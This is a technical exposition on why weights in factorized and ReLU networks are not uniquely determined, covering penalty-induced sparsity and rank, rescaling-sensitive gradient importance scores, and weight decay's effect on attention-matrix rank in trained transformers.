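In the one-input regression with $z = x^\top y$ and $\lambda = 1$, two L2-penalized factors give the lasso estimate, which rises continuously from zero once $z$ exceeds 1. With the L1 penalty $|u| + |v|$, the estimate stays at zero until $z$ reaches 2.38 and then jumps to 1.59. An analyst who adds the L1 penalty just to make the hidden units interpretable would get a different and less stable map.

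The L1 penalty can also leave ties that are more than relabelings. Consider the product

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which treats the two inputs symmetrically. With two hidden units, the smallest possible sum of absolute weights is 7.59. Apart from relabelings and sign flips, two choices of $B$ reach it, each with $A = B^\top$:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1.58&0\\0.95&1.26\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{or}\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}1.26&0.95\\0&1.58\end{pmatrix}.$$

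In the first solution, one hidden unit connects only the second input to the second output, and the other unit mixes both. In the second solution, the specialized unit connects only the first input to the first output. Someone who found only one solution might conclude that the network handles one input separately, although the map treats both inputs the same way.

### When sparse factors are identifiable

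A matrix product can determine its factors if enough is known about where their zeros are. In *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization*, Zheng, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021) ask when a product of two sparse matrices has only one factorization with an allowed pattern of zeros, counting factorizations as the same if they differ only by permuting and rescaling the hidden units.

One necessary condition for uniqueness is that every hidden unit with incoming weights also has outgoing weights, and vice versa. Otherwise the weights on one side have no effect and could take other values. Uniqueness fails for the same reason if the allowed pattern includes a hidden unit that the factors don't use.

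The problem is simpler if one factor, $B$, is known. Suppose $A$ has at most $s$ nonzero entries. Zheng and colleagues show that the product determines every such $A$ exactly when any $2s$ columns of $B$ are linearly independent. Two candidates for $A$ differ in at most $2s$ entries, so if they gave the same product, some set of at most $2s$ columns of $B$ would be linearly dependent. Conversely, if some $2s$ columns are linearly dependent, a combination of them equals zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two sparse candidates with the same product.

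If we don't know either factor but know where their zeros are, we can sometimes recover the hidden units one at a time. In the example of the symmetric matrix $W$, if we know that the second hidden unit connects only the second input to the second output, then the other three entries of $W$ come from the first unit alone. The first unit's contribution has rank 1, so its fourth entry must be $1.5 \cdot 1.5/2.5 = 0.9$. Subtracting this from 2.5 leaves 1.6 for the second unit. Zheng and colleagues generalize this reasoning into a sufficient condition, with an algorithm that checks the condition and fills in the factors.

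The other pattern of zeros would give the other L1 solution just as consistently, so the uniqueness comes from knowing the pattern. Zheng and colleagues also assume the factorization is exact. A trained network with dense layers usually satisfies neither assumption.

### Gradient scores that depend on the factors

Engineers often judge which parts of a network matter by the size of the loss gradient for their weights. Kim tested whether these judgments change when the factors change but their product does not. If the loss has slope 1 in a coefficient $w = uv$, its derivatives with respect to $u$ and $v$ are $v$ and $u$. The factors $(2, 3)$ and $(20, 0.3)$ both give $w = 6$, but the gradient has length 3.6 for the first pair and 20 for the second.

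An attention head works the same way. Multiplying its query weights by $c$ and dividing its key weights by $c$ preserves every score, but divides the query gradient by $c$ and multiplies the key gradient by $c$. If both gradients are nonzero, the head's combined gradient norm can become arbitrarily large. Kim proves that choosing a separate $c$ for each head can produce any ranking of the heads by this norm. Kim also exactly reversed the ranking of the 12 heads in one layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, without changing any of the predictions tested.

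The main experiment consisted of 66 audits of attention layers in models fine-tuned for text classification. Each audit rescaled the 12 heads of a layer by factors between 0.125 and 10, checked that no predictions changed, and ranked the heads again. The median overlap between the top three heads before and after was 1/3. Three heads chosen at random would have an average overlap of 1/4, so the typical top three after rescaling matched the original only slightly better than chance.

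Milder rescaling did less damage. Kim also ran several hundred audits of DistilBERT on a movie review task. Some of them examined *gradient clipping*, which limits how much any one example can influence private training:

| Range of rescaling factors | Mean overlap of top three heads | Examples whose clipping status changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.79 | 3.4% |
| 0.25 to 4 | 0.61 | 10.0% |
| 0.125 to 10 | 0.51 | 19.0% |

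The changed rankings can affect a pruned model's accuracy. In one case, Kim started with an ELECTRA model that had 144 heads and 95.18% accuracy on movie reviews, and removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients. With the original weights, accuracy fell to 50.92%, about the level of guessing. After a rescaling that changed no predictions, the same procedure removed 18 of the same heads and four different ones, and the pruned model had 94.84% accuracy. The first pruning removed every head in the final layer, while the second kept two of them.

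This was the largest gap in 14 such comparisons, and different choices of heads often gave similar accuracy. In six LoRA adapters, rescaling substantially changed which quarter of the hidden coordinates had the smallest gradients, but the median accuracy gap after pruning was at most 0.34 percentage points.

Kim proposes several scores that don't have this problem:

- Multiplying each weight block's norm by its gradient norm cancels the rescaling. In the scalar example, this gives 6 for each factor in both pairs.
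- Rescaling each pair of factors to equal norms before computing the gradients has the same purpose.
- Removing a head and measuring how much the outputs change avoids gradients altogether.
- The last score is unaffected by any invertible $G$. It is the norm of

$$\Pi_B Z + Z\Pi_A - \Pi_B Z\Pi_A,$$

where $Z$ is again the gradient with respect to the product, and $\Pi_B$ and $\Pi_A$ project onto the column space of $B$ and the row space of $A$. This is the part of $Z$ that one can follow, to first order, without raising the rank of the product. It scores the product as a whole, because individual hidden coordinates have no meaning that survives every $G$.

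The first three methods chose the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 audits, and equalizing the norms made the two pruned ELECTRA models identical. This invariance does not by itself show that a score chooses good heads.

Weight decay would already remove the rescaling that the attention audits use, because balanced factors have equal norms. A rotation doesn't change the gradient norm of a whole head, so ranking heads by gradient norm is well defined at an exact minimum of the penalized loss. The ranking is also redundant, because the loss gradients there are $-\lambda A$ and $-\lambda B$ by stationarity, so it matches the ranking by the nuclear norm of each head's factor product.

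Real training stops short of an exact minimum, but the factors in trained models are often close to balanced in norm. Kim found that in eight public models, the norms of a head's query and key weights differed by at most 19%, and those of its value and output weights by at most 43%. Equalizing the norms would take rescaling factors between 0.84 and 1.08, a much narrower range than the one used in even the mildest audits. But larger imbalances can arise after training, because some compression methods rescale adjacent layers before pruning.

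Even perfectly balanced factors can be rotated without changing their product. A ranking of a LoRA adapter's hidden coordinates, for instance, would depend on an arbitrary rotation unless some rule fixes the coordinates, such as using the singular vectors of $BA$.

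## How much of this survives nonlinear activations?

Placing a ReLU between two layers removes the rotations that left the hidden weights of a linear network undetermined. In most two-layer networks, the function then determines the neurons up to their scale and order. But training data constrain the weights less than the whole function does, and very different functions can minimize the same penalized loss.

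### What the function reveals about each neuron

A two-layer ReLU network with one output computes

$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k\,(w_k^\top x + b_k)_+, \qquad (t)_+ = \max(t, 0),$$

where $w_k$ contains the incoming weights of neuron $k$, $b_k$ is its bias and $v_k$ is its outgoing weight. Since $(ct)_+ = c\,(t)_+$ for positive $c$, multiplying $w_k$ and $b_k$ by $c$ and dividing $v_k$ by $c$ changes nothing. Reordering the neurons changes nothing either.

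Rotating the factors changes the function when there is a ReLU between them. For example, the original balanced factors of the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1 still map the input $(1, 0)$ to $(4, 0)$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes the hidden values 1.41 and −1.41, so the ReLU sets the second to zero and the output becomes $(2, 1)$.

What makes a neuron visible is its bend. The function $f$ changes slope along the boundary $w_k^\top x + b_k = 0$, where neuron $k$ switches on. If no other neuron has the same boundary, $f$ determines where the boundary lies and how sharp the bend is, which is $v_k\|w_k\|$. The bend alone doesn't show on which side the neuron is active, because $v(t)_+$ and $v(-t)_+$ differ only by the linear function $vt$. The rest of the function usually settles this, but not always:

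$$(x)_+ - 2(x-1)_+ + (x-2)_+ \;=\; (-x)_+ - 2(1-x)_+ + (2-x)_+.$$

Both sides equal the same tent function, which peaks at 1 when $x = 1$ and is zero outside the interval from 0 to 2. But every incoming weight is $+1$ on the left and $-1$ on the right.

Such cases are rare in two-layer networks. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), earlier work has classified them completely and shown that, for generic parameters, the only symmetries are reordering and rescaling neurons. The exceptions involve groups of neurons that combine into a linear function. For example, $(t)_+ - (-t)_+ = t$, so a pair of neurons can act as one linear unit. Several such pairs form a linear layer, which again has a rotational symmetry.

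Deeper networks have more of these hidden symmetries. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a neuron in the next layer with only positive weights and a positive bias never switches off. If a layer has several such neurons, one can mix them slightly and undo the mixing in the following layer. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, a set of parameters with positive measure has no hidden symmetries. Its results suggest that such parameters become less common with depth and more common as the input dimension and width grow together.

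Identifiability also depends on the activation function. Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, the function a tanh network computes determines its parameters up to reordering and sign flips. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) cites similar results for polynomial activations of sufficiently high degree, with rescaling in place of sign flips.

### A lasso over neurons

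For a neuron with several outputs, let $v$ be the vector of its outgoing weights. As with factorized coefficients, its L2 penalty $\tfrac12(\|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2)$ is at least $\|w\|\,\|v\|$, or $|v|\,\|w\|$ with one output, and rescaling the neuron can always reach this bound. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *PathProx* that the balance condition for this minimum, $\|w\| = \|v\|$, holds for every ReLU neuron in any architecture. It is weaker than balance in linear networks, where the inner products between different neurons' weights also have to match.

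We can scale each $w_k$ to length 1 and multiply $v_k$ by the original length of $w_k$. The penalty in a two-layer network is then $\sum_k\|v_k\|$. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, point out that weight decay here acts as a group lasso, with one group per neuron, although it looks like ridge regression.

This sparsity is over neurons rather than inputs. A neuron with incoming weights $(1, 0)$ receives the same penalty as one with $(0.6, 0.8)$, although the first uses one input and the second uses two. As in ridge, rotating a neuron's incoming weights doesn't change the penalty.

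With one input and unpenalized biases, the penalty is the total amount by which the function's slope changes. The tent's slope goes from 0 to 1, then to −1, then back to 0, so its penalty is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$.

Yang and colleagues note that ordinary gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds the sparse solutions, even though they exist. Their algorithm uses the product form of the penalty and sets whole neurons to zero when their weights fall below a threshold. The number of active neurons in a network trained the usual way may therefore reflect the optimizer more than the penalty.

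### The set of optimal networks

Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 how to rewrite the training problem for a two-layer ReLU network, which is nonconvex in the weights, as a convex problem. They group neurons by the training examples that switch them on. Within one group, a neuron's output on the training data is linear in its incoming weights. With $n$ examples, the number of groups is finite but can grow roughly as $n^r$, where $r$ is the rank of the inputs.

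Each group needs at most one neuron per output sign. If two neurons have positive outgoing weights and switch on for the same examples, we can rescale them so that both outgoing weights are 1, then replace them with a single neuron whose incoming weights are the sum of theirs. By the triangle inequality, this does not increase the penalty. The convex problem therefore has two unknown vectors per group, one for each sign, with linear constraints that keep each vector in its group. Its penalty is the sum of the vectors' unsquared L2 norms, so the problem is a constrained group lasso. It has the same minimum as the original problem if the network is wide enough, and a width of $n+1$ always suffices.

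*Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) uses this to describe every optimal network. All optimal networks make the same predictions on the training data. For each group and sign, the incoming weights also point in the same direction in every optimal network that uses such a neuron. Only the neurons' sizes can vary, and some can be zero. The fixed direction corresponds to the fixed sign of a lasso coefficient.

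To see how much this leaves open, take five observations of two inputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |

The functions $|x_1 + x_2|$ and $|x_1 - x_2|$ both fit these data exactly. Each needs two neurons, such as $(x_1+x_2)_+$ and $(-x_1-x_2)_+$ for the first, and has a penalty of $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$. No exact fit has a smaller penalty, because the slope must change by at least 2 along each axis, and each neuron contributes at most $\sqrt2$ times its penalty to the two changes combined.

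At the new input $(1, 1)$, however, the first function predicts 2 and the second predicts 0, so raising both inputs together has a strong effect in the first and none in the second. Every weighted average of the two functions is also optimal, so the data and the penalty together don't determine whether the inputs reinforce or cancel each other. The direction of each possible neuron is fixed, but this doesn't help us interpret the model because we don't know which neurons to include.

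This tie is possible because the example fails Mishkin and Pilanci's uniqueness condition. The condition covers every neuron that appears in any optimal network. If these neurons' output vectors on the training data are linearly independent, the optimal network is unique, up to reordering neurons and splitting one into proportional copies. In the example, the output vectors of the first function's two neurons have the same sum as those of the second function's two neurons, so the vectors are linearly dependent.

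The paper also gives a condition that is easier to check. Suppose the inputs are continuous and we allow only $p$ groups of neurons. The solution of this restricted problem is almost surely unique if each group is active on at least $p$ times as many examples as there are inputs, and no group needs both output signs. With 20 inputs and 10 groups, each group must be active on at least 200 examples. A solution of the restricted problem is a stationary point of the original training problem, but not necessarily a global minimum.

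Ties also matter on real data. Mishkin and Pilanci trained two-layer networks on ten small classification datasets, then searched the set of optimal networks for members with different properties. The networks in each row below minimize the same training objective, but their median test accuracies differ:

| Dataset | Smallest norm in the convex problem | Approximately largest norm | Lowest validation error | Lowest test error |
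|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 66% | 69% | 65% | 64% |
| Mammographic | 77% | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| Horse colic | 75% | 59% | 74% | 85% |
| Parkinsons | 74% | 74% | 65% | 88% |

Selection uses squared error, so the last column doesn't always have the highest accuracy. An analyst couldn't select a network by its test error in practice, but the column helps show how widely optimal networks can differ. On the horse colic data, the best and worst differed by 26 percentage points.

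### More tasks can make the function unique

With one input, the solution can be non-unique even when the dataset isn't symmetric. Let $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$ and $y = 0, 0, 1, 3$. The function $(x-1)_+ + (x-2)_+$ uses two neurons to connect the points with straight lines of slopes 0, 1 and 2. The single neuron $2(x-1.5)_+$ also passes through all four points. Both functions have a total slope change of 2, the minimum, but at $x = 1.5$ they predict 0.5 and 0. Slightly different values of $y$ would still leave more than one minimizer.

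Penalizing the biases can make the fit with the smallest penalty unique. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index*, cite a proof of this for networks with one input and one hidden layer.

Training the network on a second task can break them as well. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) studies networks that fit several sets of labels for the same inputs, with one output per task. The tasks interact because a neuron with outgoing weights $v$ adds $\|v\|$, the L2 norm across tasks, to the training penalty. Two tasks that share a neuron therefore incur a smaller penalty than two that use separate ones.

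We can add a second task to the example, with values 0, 0, 0, 1. Joining the points with straight lines in both tasks takes one neuron at $x = 1$ with outgoing weights $(1, 0)$ and one at $x = 2$ with $(1, 1)$, for a total penalty of $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. Keeping the first task's bend at 1.5 would require a neuron at $x = 1.5$ with weights $(2, 0)$ and another at $x = 2$ with $(0, 1)$, for a total penalty of 3.

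Nakhleh and colleagues prove that joining neighboring data points with straight lines is always optimal, and they identify exactly when other functions tie with this solution. Each interior data point has a vector of slope changes, with one entry per task. Other functions tie only if the vectors at two neighboring interior points are both nonzero and point in the same direction. With one task, this means the slope changes in the same direction at both points, which is common. With two or more tasks whose labels come from a continuous distribution, ties have probability zero. A second task that copies the first wouldn't make ties less common, because its slope changes would always match those of the first.

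The theorem covers networks with one input and one hidden layer that fit the data exactly with the smallest L2 penalty. The hidden layer must be wide enough, and the penalty must leave out the biases and a direct linear connection from input to output. Under these conditions, the fitted function between the first and last data points is also a kernel solution, the exact fit with the smallest norm in an RKHS that penalizes the squared slope.

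So the whole function is unique, but the weights are not. Replacing $(x-1)_+$ with $(1-x)_+$ changes the network's output by a linear function, which the free linear connection can cancel, so the sign of an incoming weight is arbitrary even in this favorable case.

The second task can be unrelated to the first. In one experiment, Nakhleh and colleagues trained networks on five points from three random starts and got three different functions with the same value of the training objective. When they added a second output with random labels, all three runs connected the points with straight lines. This agreement comes from the penalty, like ridge's equal split between identical columns. It isn't evidence that the function is right, because random labels contain no information about the first task.

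For several inputs, they prove an approximate result. Suppose a neuron has outgoing weight $v$ for one task and weights of total norm $c$ for the others. If $v$ is small compared with $c$, then

$$\sqrt{v^2 + c^2} \approx c + \frac{v^2}{2c}.$$

When a network is trained on many tasks, the penalty on any one task is nearly quadratic, as in ridge regression on the hidden neurons' outputs. This approximation holds near the optimum, with all the other weights fixed. The resulting kernel depends on which neurons the network has learned, so the analyst doesn't choose it beforehand.

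### Adding linear layers favors fewer directions

Depth changes the penalty even when it doesn't change which functions the network can compute. Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, replace the incoming weight matrix $W$ of a two-layer ReLU network by a product of $L-1$ matrices with no activations between them. Applying the result for linear networks to this product gives the cost of the whole network:

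$$\frac1L\|a\|^2 + \frac{L-1}{L}\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/(L-1)},$$

where $a$ contains the outgoing weights and $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$. The penalty on $W$ is a power of its Schatten-$2/(L-1)$ quasi-norm. To get the cost of a function, one still has to minimize over the scale of each neuron and over all the networks that compute the function.

In the example with five observations, the two neurons of $|x_1+x_2|$ have incoming weights in opposite directions, so $W$ has rank 1. The same is true of $|x_1-x_2|$. Their equal average is $\max(|x_1|, |x_2|)$, which uses all four neurons and has a $W$ of rank 2. Ongie and Willett's formulas for such weights give these costs:

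| Total layers $L$ | Either function | Their average, with four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 2.14 |

Linear layers therefore eliminate the average, but the two original functions remain tied. An analyst who trained several networks might find only these two functions instead of a continuum, but they would still differ in how the inputs interact.

Ongie and Willett prove that if two functions have the same two-layer cost, but $W$ has rank 1 for one and higher rank for the other, the rank-1 function has the lower cost when $L = 3$. But lower rank doesn't always mean lower cost overall. In one example, the data lie on two rays from the origin, and the network can use neurons along the two rays or align all of them with a single direction. Alignment lowers the rank but requires outgoing weights that are 32% larger if the rays are 99 degrees apart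 and 37% larger if they are about 94 degrees apart. With three layers, the aligned network has the lower cost at 99 degrees and the higher cost at about 94 degrees.

Parkinson and colleagues connect this penalty to a property of the whole function, its *index rank*. This is the rank of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top]$, which equals the number of independent input directions along which $f$ varies. The function $|x_1+x_2|$ has index rank 1, because it is constant along $(1, -1)$, while $\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$ has index rank 2. If $R_L(f)$ is the cost with $L$ layers and $r$ is the index rank, they prove that

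$$R_2(f)^{2/L} \;\le\; R_L(f) \;\le\; r^{\,1-2/L}\,R_2(f)^{2/L},$$

and that $R_L(f)$ approaches $r$ as $L$ grows. The penalty thus increasingly favors functions of few directions. These need not be functions of few inputs, since one direction can combine all of them.

Adding too many linear layers can favor a function of the wrong rank. Parkinson and colleagues generated 32 observations from $(x_1)_+ - (x_2)_+$, which has index rank 2 and a two-layer cost of 2. A function of index rank 1 can also fit these points if it zigzags enough, but its two-layer cost is about 287.5. With $L$ layers, the true function's cost is still 2, while the zigzag function's is $287.5^{2/L}$, which falls below 2 at 17 layers. In experiments with three to nine layers and standard training, they never got too low a rank. With slightly noisy labels and a well-chosen depth, the effective rank was almost always correct.

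### Rank in very deep ReLU networks

When every hidden layer has a ReLU, no explicit formula for the cost is known. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) shows that, as depth goes to infinity, the cost per layer lies between two kinds of rank. The *Jacobian rank* is the largest rank of the function's matrix of derivatives at any point. The *bottleneck rank* is the smallest number $k$ such that the function can compress its input to $k$ numbers and compute the output from those, with both steps continuous and piecewise linear.

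The upper bound comes from building such a network. A few layers compress the input to $k$ numbers, a few more compute the output, and all the layers between them copy the $k$ numbers. Each copying layer adds $k$ to the sum of squared weights, so these layers account for most of the sum when the network is deep enough. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank. The Jacobian and bottleneck ranks often agree, but a function that wraps a ring-shaped set of inputs around a closed loop has Jacobian rank 1 and bottleneck rank 2. Each small piece of the loop is one-dimensional, but no single number can vary continuously around the whole loop and have a different value at every point.

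Neither rank measures the number of relevant inputs. A nonconstant function with a single output has rank 1 in both senses, even if it depends on a thousand inputs in complicated ways, because the network can compute the output early and copy it through the remaining layers. Index rank would distinguish between such functions.

A low rank also leaves the function far from determined. Any finite dataset without contradictory labels has a rank-1 fit, which places the inputs at different points on a line and then maps the line through the required outputs. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, therefore adds the next term in the approximation:

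$$\text{cost} \approx L\cdot\text{rank} + \text{irregularity}.$$

The irregularity term can help decide between functions of the same rank, and it becomes very large for rank-1 functions that must pass through many scattered outputs. In Jacot's experiments, deeper networks had lower ranks until training failed beyond 25 layers, but no network that fit the data had a rank below the true one.

This work also implies that, at large depth, almost every weight matrix of a minimum-cost network has as many singular values close to 1 as the function's limiting rank, and the others shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt L$. This determines the approximate rank of the matrices but doesn't give their individual entries a meaning.

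### Why averaging two solutions can fail

With a convex loss and a convex penalty, the average of two optimal functions is also optimal, which is why the two-layer example had a continuum of solutions. In deeper ReLU networks, the penalty can be nonconvex. Ongie and Parhi prove that the set of functions with penalty at most 1 is not convex when the network has more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, and the domain has nonempty interior.

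Their proof averages two functions that each vary in only one direction. For example, let

$$f(x) = \big((x_1)_+,\,0\big), \qquad g(x) = \big(0,\,(x_2)_+\big).$$

With the average squared norm of the layers as the penalty, each function costs 1 at every depth, since one number with weight 1 can pass through all the layers. Their average has two nonzero singular values of ½ wherever both inputs are positive. Ongie and Parhi's lower bound then gives a cost of at least

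$$2\left(\tfrac12\right)^{2/L} = 2^{\,1-2/L},$$

and running the two networks side by side attains it. The cost is 1 with two layers, 1.26 with three and 1.74 with ten. The average is more expensive because it has to carry two numbers through every layer, and halving their size saves less and less as depth grows.

So if two training runs find different functions with the same objective value, the average of those functions may have a worse objective value than either. It could still predict better on new data, since the theorem concerns only the penalty. The theorem also doesn't establish how often such ties occur. When they do, the average function isn't necessarily a fair summary of the solutions, unlike the midpoint of a segment of lasso solutions.

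Averaging two networks' weights can fail even when the networks compute the same function. The network for $|x_1+x_2|$ has two neurons, with incoming weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. If a second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, averaging makes every incoming weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero everywhere.

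## Does weight decay lower the rank of weight products in trained transformers?

In each attention head of a transformer, the query and key weights act through their product, and so do the value and output weights. An L2 penalty on these matrices should therefore act as a nuclear-norm penalty on the products and lower their rank. In experiments, stronger weight decay does lower the rank, but at the usual setting of 0.1 the reduction is noticeable in some models and almost absent in others. The experiments use AdamW, whose weight decay is not exactly an L2 penalty, so the theory applies to them only in part.

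### Five singular values under two penalties

Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear network. Suppose the target is a diagonal matrix $S$ with entries 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. We can fit it with a product $BA$ or with a single matrix $W$, using half the squared error as the loss and $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of squared weights as the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best fits have these singular values:

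| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Product of two factors | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Single matrix | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The penalty on the factors acts like the lasso, subtracting 0.5 from each singular value and stopping at zero. The penalty on the single matrix divides each singular value by 1.5, as ridge regression would, so the rank stays at 5 however large $\lambda$ is.

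Large language models usually stop training well before they converge, so a result about the best fit may not apply to them. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore also prove that the two penalties come to agree during training. Under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, the imbalance between the factors satisfies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(B^\top B - AA^\top\big) = -2\lambda\big(B^\top B - AA^\top\big).$$

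Any loss adds the same term to the derivatives of $B^\top B$ and $AA^\top$, so that term cancels in their difference, the imbalance. Weight decay then shrinks the imbalance in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. As long as the factors stay bounded, the gap between the L2 penalty and the nuclear norm is at most a constant multiple of the square root of the imbalance, so it also shrinks exponentially.

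For example, let $w = uv$ start with $u = 3$ and $v = 1$, and suppose the loss holds $w$ at 3. The penalty $\tfrac12(u^2+v^2)$ is 5, which exceeds $|w|$ by 2. By time $t = 1/\lambda$, the imbalance $u^2 - v^2$ has fallen from 8 to 1.08, and the excess penalty from 2 to 0.05.

From then on, training effectively penalizes the nuclear norm of the product, but the product doesn't necessarily have low rank yet. Kobayashi and colleagues also note that training the factors can lead to a different solution from training the product directly, even though the local minima of the two problems correspond.

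### What changes with AdamW

Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same number, so weights with large gradients shrink less. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed AdamW to avoid this. With learning rate $\eta$, its step is

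$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i} + \epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_i,$$

where $\hat m_i$ and $\hat v_i$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The decay term stays outside the division, so every weight shrinks at the same relative rate.

For plain stochastic gradient descent, Loshchilov and Hutter show that this separate decay step is identical to an L2 penalty with a suitably rescaled coefficient. For optimizers that scale different weights differently, no single L2 coefficient reproduces it. But if the denominators were fixed numbers $s_i$, the decay would correspond to the weighted penalty

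$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i\theta_i^2.$$

A weight with ten times the typical gradient would then have ten times the penalty coefficient. If all entries of $A$ had the same denominator $s_A$ and all entries of $B$ had $s_B$, the smallest penalty over all factorizations of $W$ would still be a multiple of the nuclear norm, $\sqrt{s_As_B}\,\|W\|_*$. If the denominators differed within a factor, the smallest penalty would generally depend on more than the singular values of $W$.

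In practice the denominators change throughout training, which can remove the penalty almost entirely. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) study AdamW without $\epsilon$, using the full dataset at every step. They prove that if it converges under standard settings, it converges to a KKT point of the *unpenalized* loss, subject to the constraint that no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$ in absolute value. At $\lambda = 0.5$ this limit is 2. The target with five singular values has factors with no entry above 1, so AdamW could fit it exactly and keep all five. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the limit is 10, which is 500 times the standard deviation of the initial weights in Kobayashi and colleagues' language models.

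Kobayashi and colleagues keep $\epsilon$ in the calculation. If AdamW comes to rest at weights far below $1/\lambda$, the gradient $g$ of the loss satisfies

$$\lambda\theta = -\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon} \approx -\frac{g}{\epsilon}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g \approx -\epsilon\lambda\theta.$$

This is the condition for a minimum with an L2 penalty of strength $\epsilon\lambda$, so the nuclear-norm theory still applies in principle. But with the paper's language-model settings of $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the strength is only $10^{-9}$, which is too weak to explain a visible drop in rank.

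Noise from training on small random batches is a more likely explanation. It keeps the typical gradient size well above zero even where the average gradient is close to zero. The denominators then change slowly, so the calculation that treats them as fixed is a reasonable approximation, though it doesn't prove the result for AdamW.

The balancing result also needs changes, because the loss terms cancel only when the optimizer scales the gradients of both factors equally. Kobayashi and colleagues extend it to noisy training with momentum and decoupled weight decay, where the imbalance shrinks exponentially to a remainder that depends partly on the noise. Their extension doesn't cover Adam's division by a running estimate of gradient size. The identity between the nuclear norm and the smallest L2 penalty on the factors doesn't depend on the optimizer, but whether AdamW balances the factors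 and lowers the rank is an empirical question.

### Lower rank in small language and vision models

Kobayashi and colleagues measure rank by counting how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach 95% of the sum of all singular values, then dividing by the total number of them. In the example with five singular values, this *pseudo-rank* is 60% for the product and 100% for the single matrix.

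The first experiment used a two-layer transformer trained with AdamW on a memory task. The model receives 20 pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and must output the second token of that pair. Stronger weight decay in the attention layers gave lower pseudo-ranks. The imbalance between the factors also approached zero, and did so faster with stronger decay, even though the theorem doesn't cover AdamW.

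The same relation held in 125-million-parameter language models trained on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In both cases, a weight decay of 0.1 in the attention layers noticeably lowered the rank of both products compared with no decay. The reported weight decay for GPT-3 and Llama 2 is also 0.1.

Lower rank had a small effect on the language models' performance. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), with standard errors of at most 0.03 for these settings. The feed-forward layers are the other main part of a transformer.

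| Decay in feed-forward layers | No decay in attention | 0.1 in attention | 0.25 in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Some weight decay in the attention layers helped, but values above 0.1 hurt slightly. The feed-forward layers still benefited from a value of 0.25, so using one value for the whole network was not the best choice. Weight decay in the feed-forward layers also mattered more overall.

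Kobayashi and colleagues also examined the published weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The lengths of corresponding query and key weight vectors mostly matched, and the L2 penalty on each head's factors almost equaled the nuclear norm of their product. These results are weak evidence that weight decay lowered the rank, because a full-rank product can also have balanced factors, and independent random matrices of this shape are already close to balanced before training.

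Very strong weight decay affects the factors themselves. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) compares small two-layer transformers trained with AdamW at decay 0 and 0.8. At 0.8, the query and key matrices shrink and their rows align with each other. A matrix whose rows lie along only a few directions has low rank.

### Nearly full rank at the default setting

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank measurements on larger, more modern models. They trained OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, at eleven decay values from 0 to 1. Each head's products are 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, but their rank can't exceed 128 because the head's queries and keys have length 128.

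Stronger decay again lowered the rank of both products, but at the default of 0.1 both were nearly full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the pseudo-rank of the query–key product, while the value–output product stayed close to full rank. In models with the Llama-2 architecture, the rank of the value–output product hardly changed up to a decay of 1.0. At higher values, both the rank and the models' performance collapsed.

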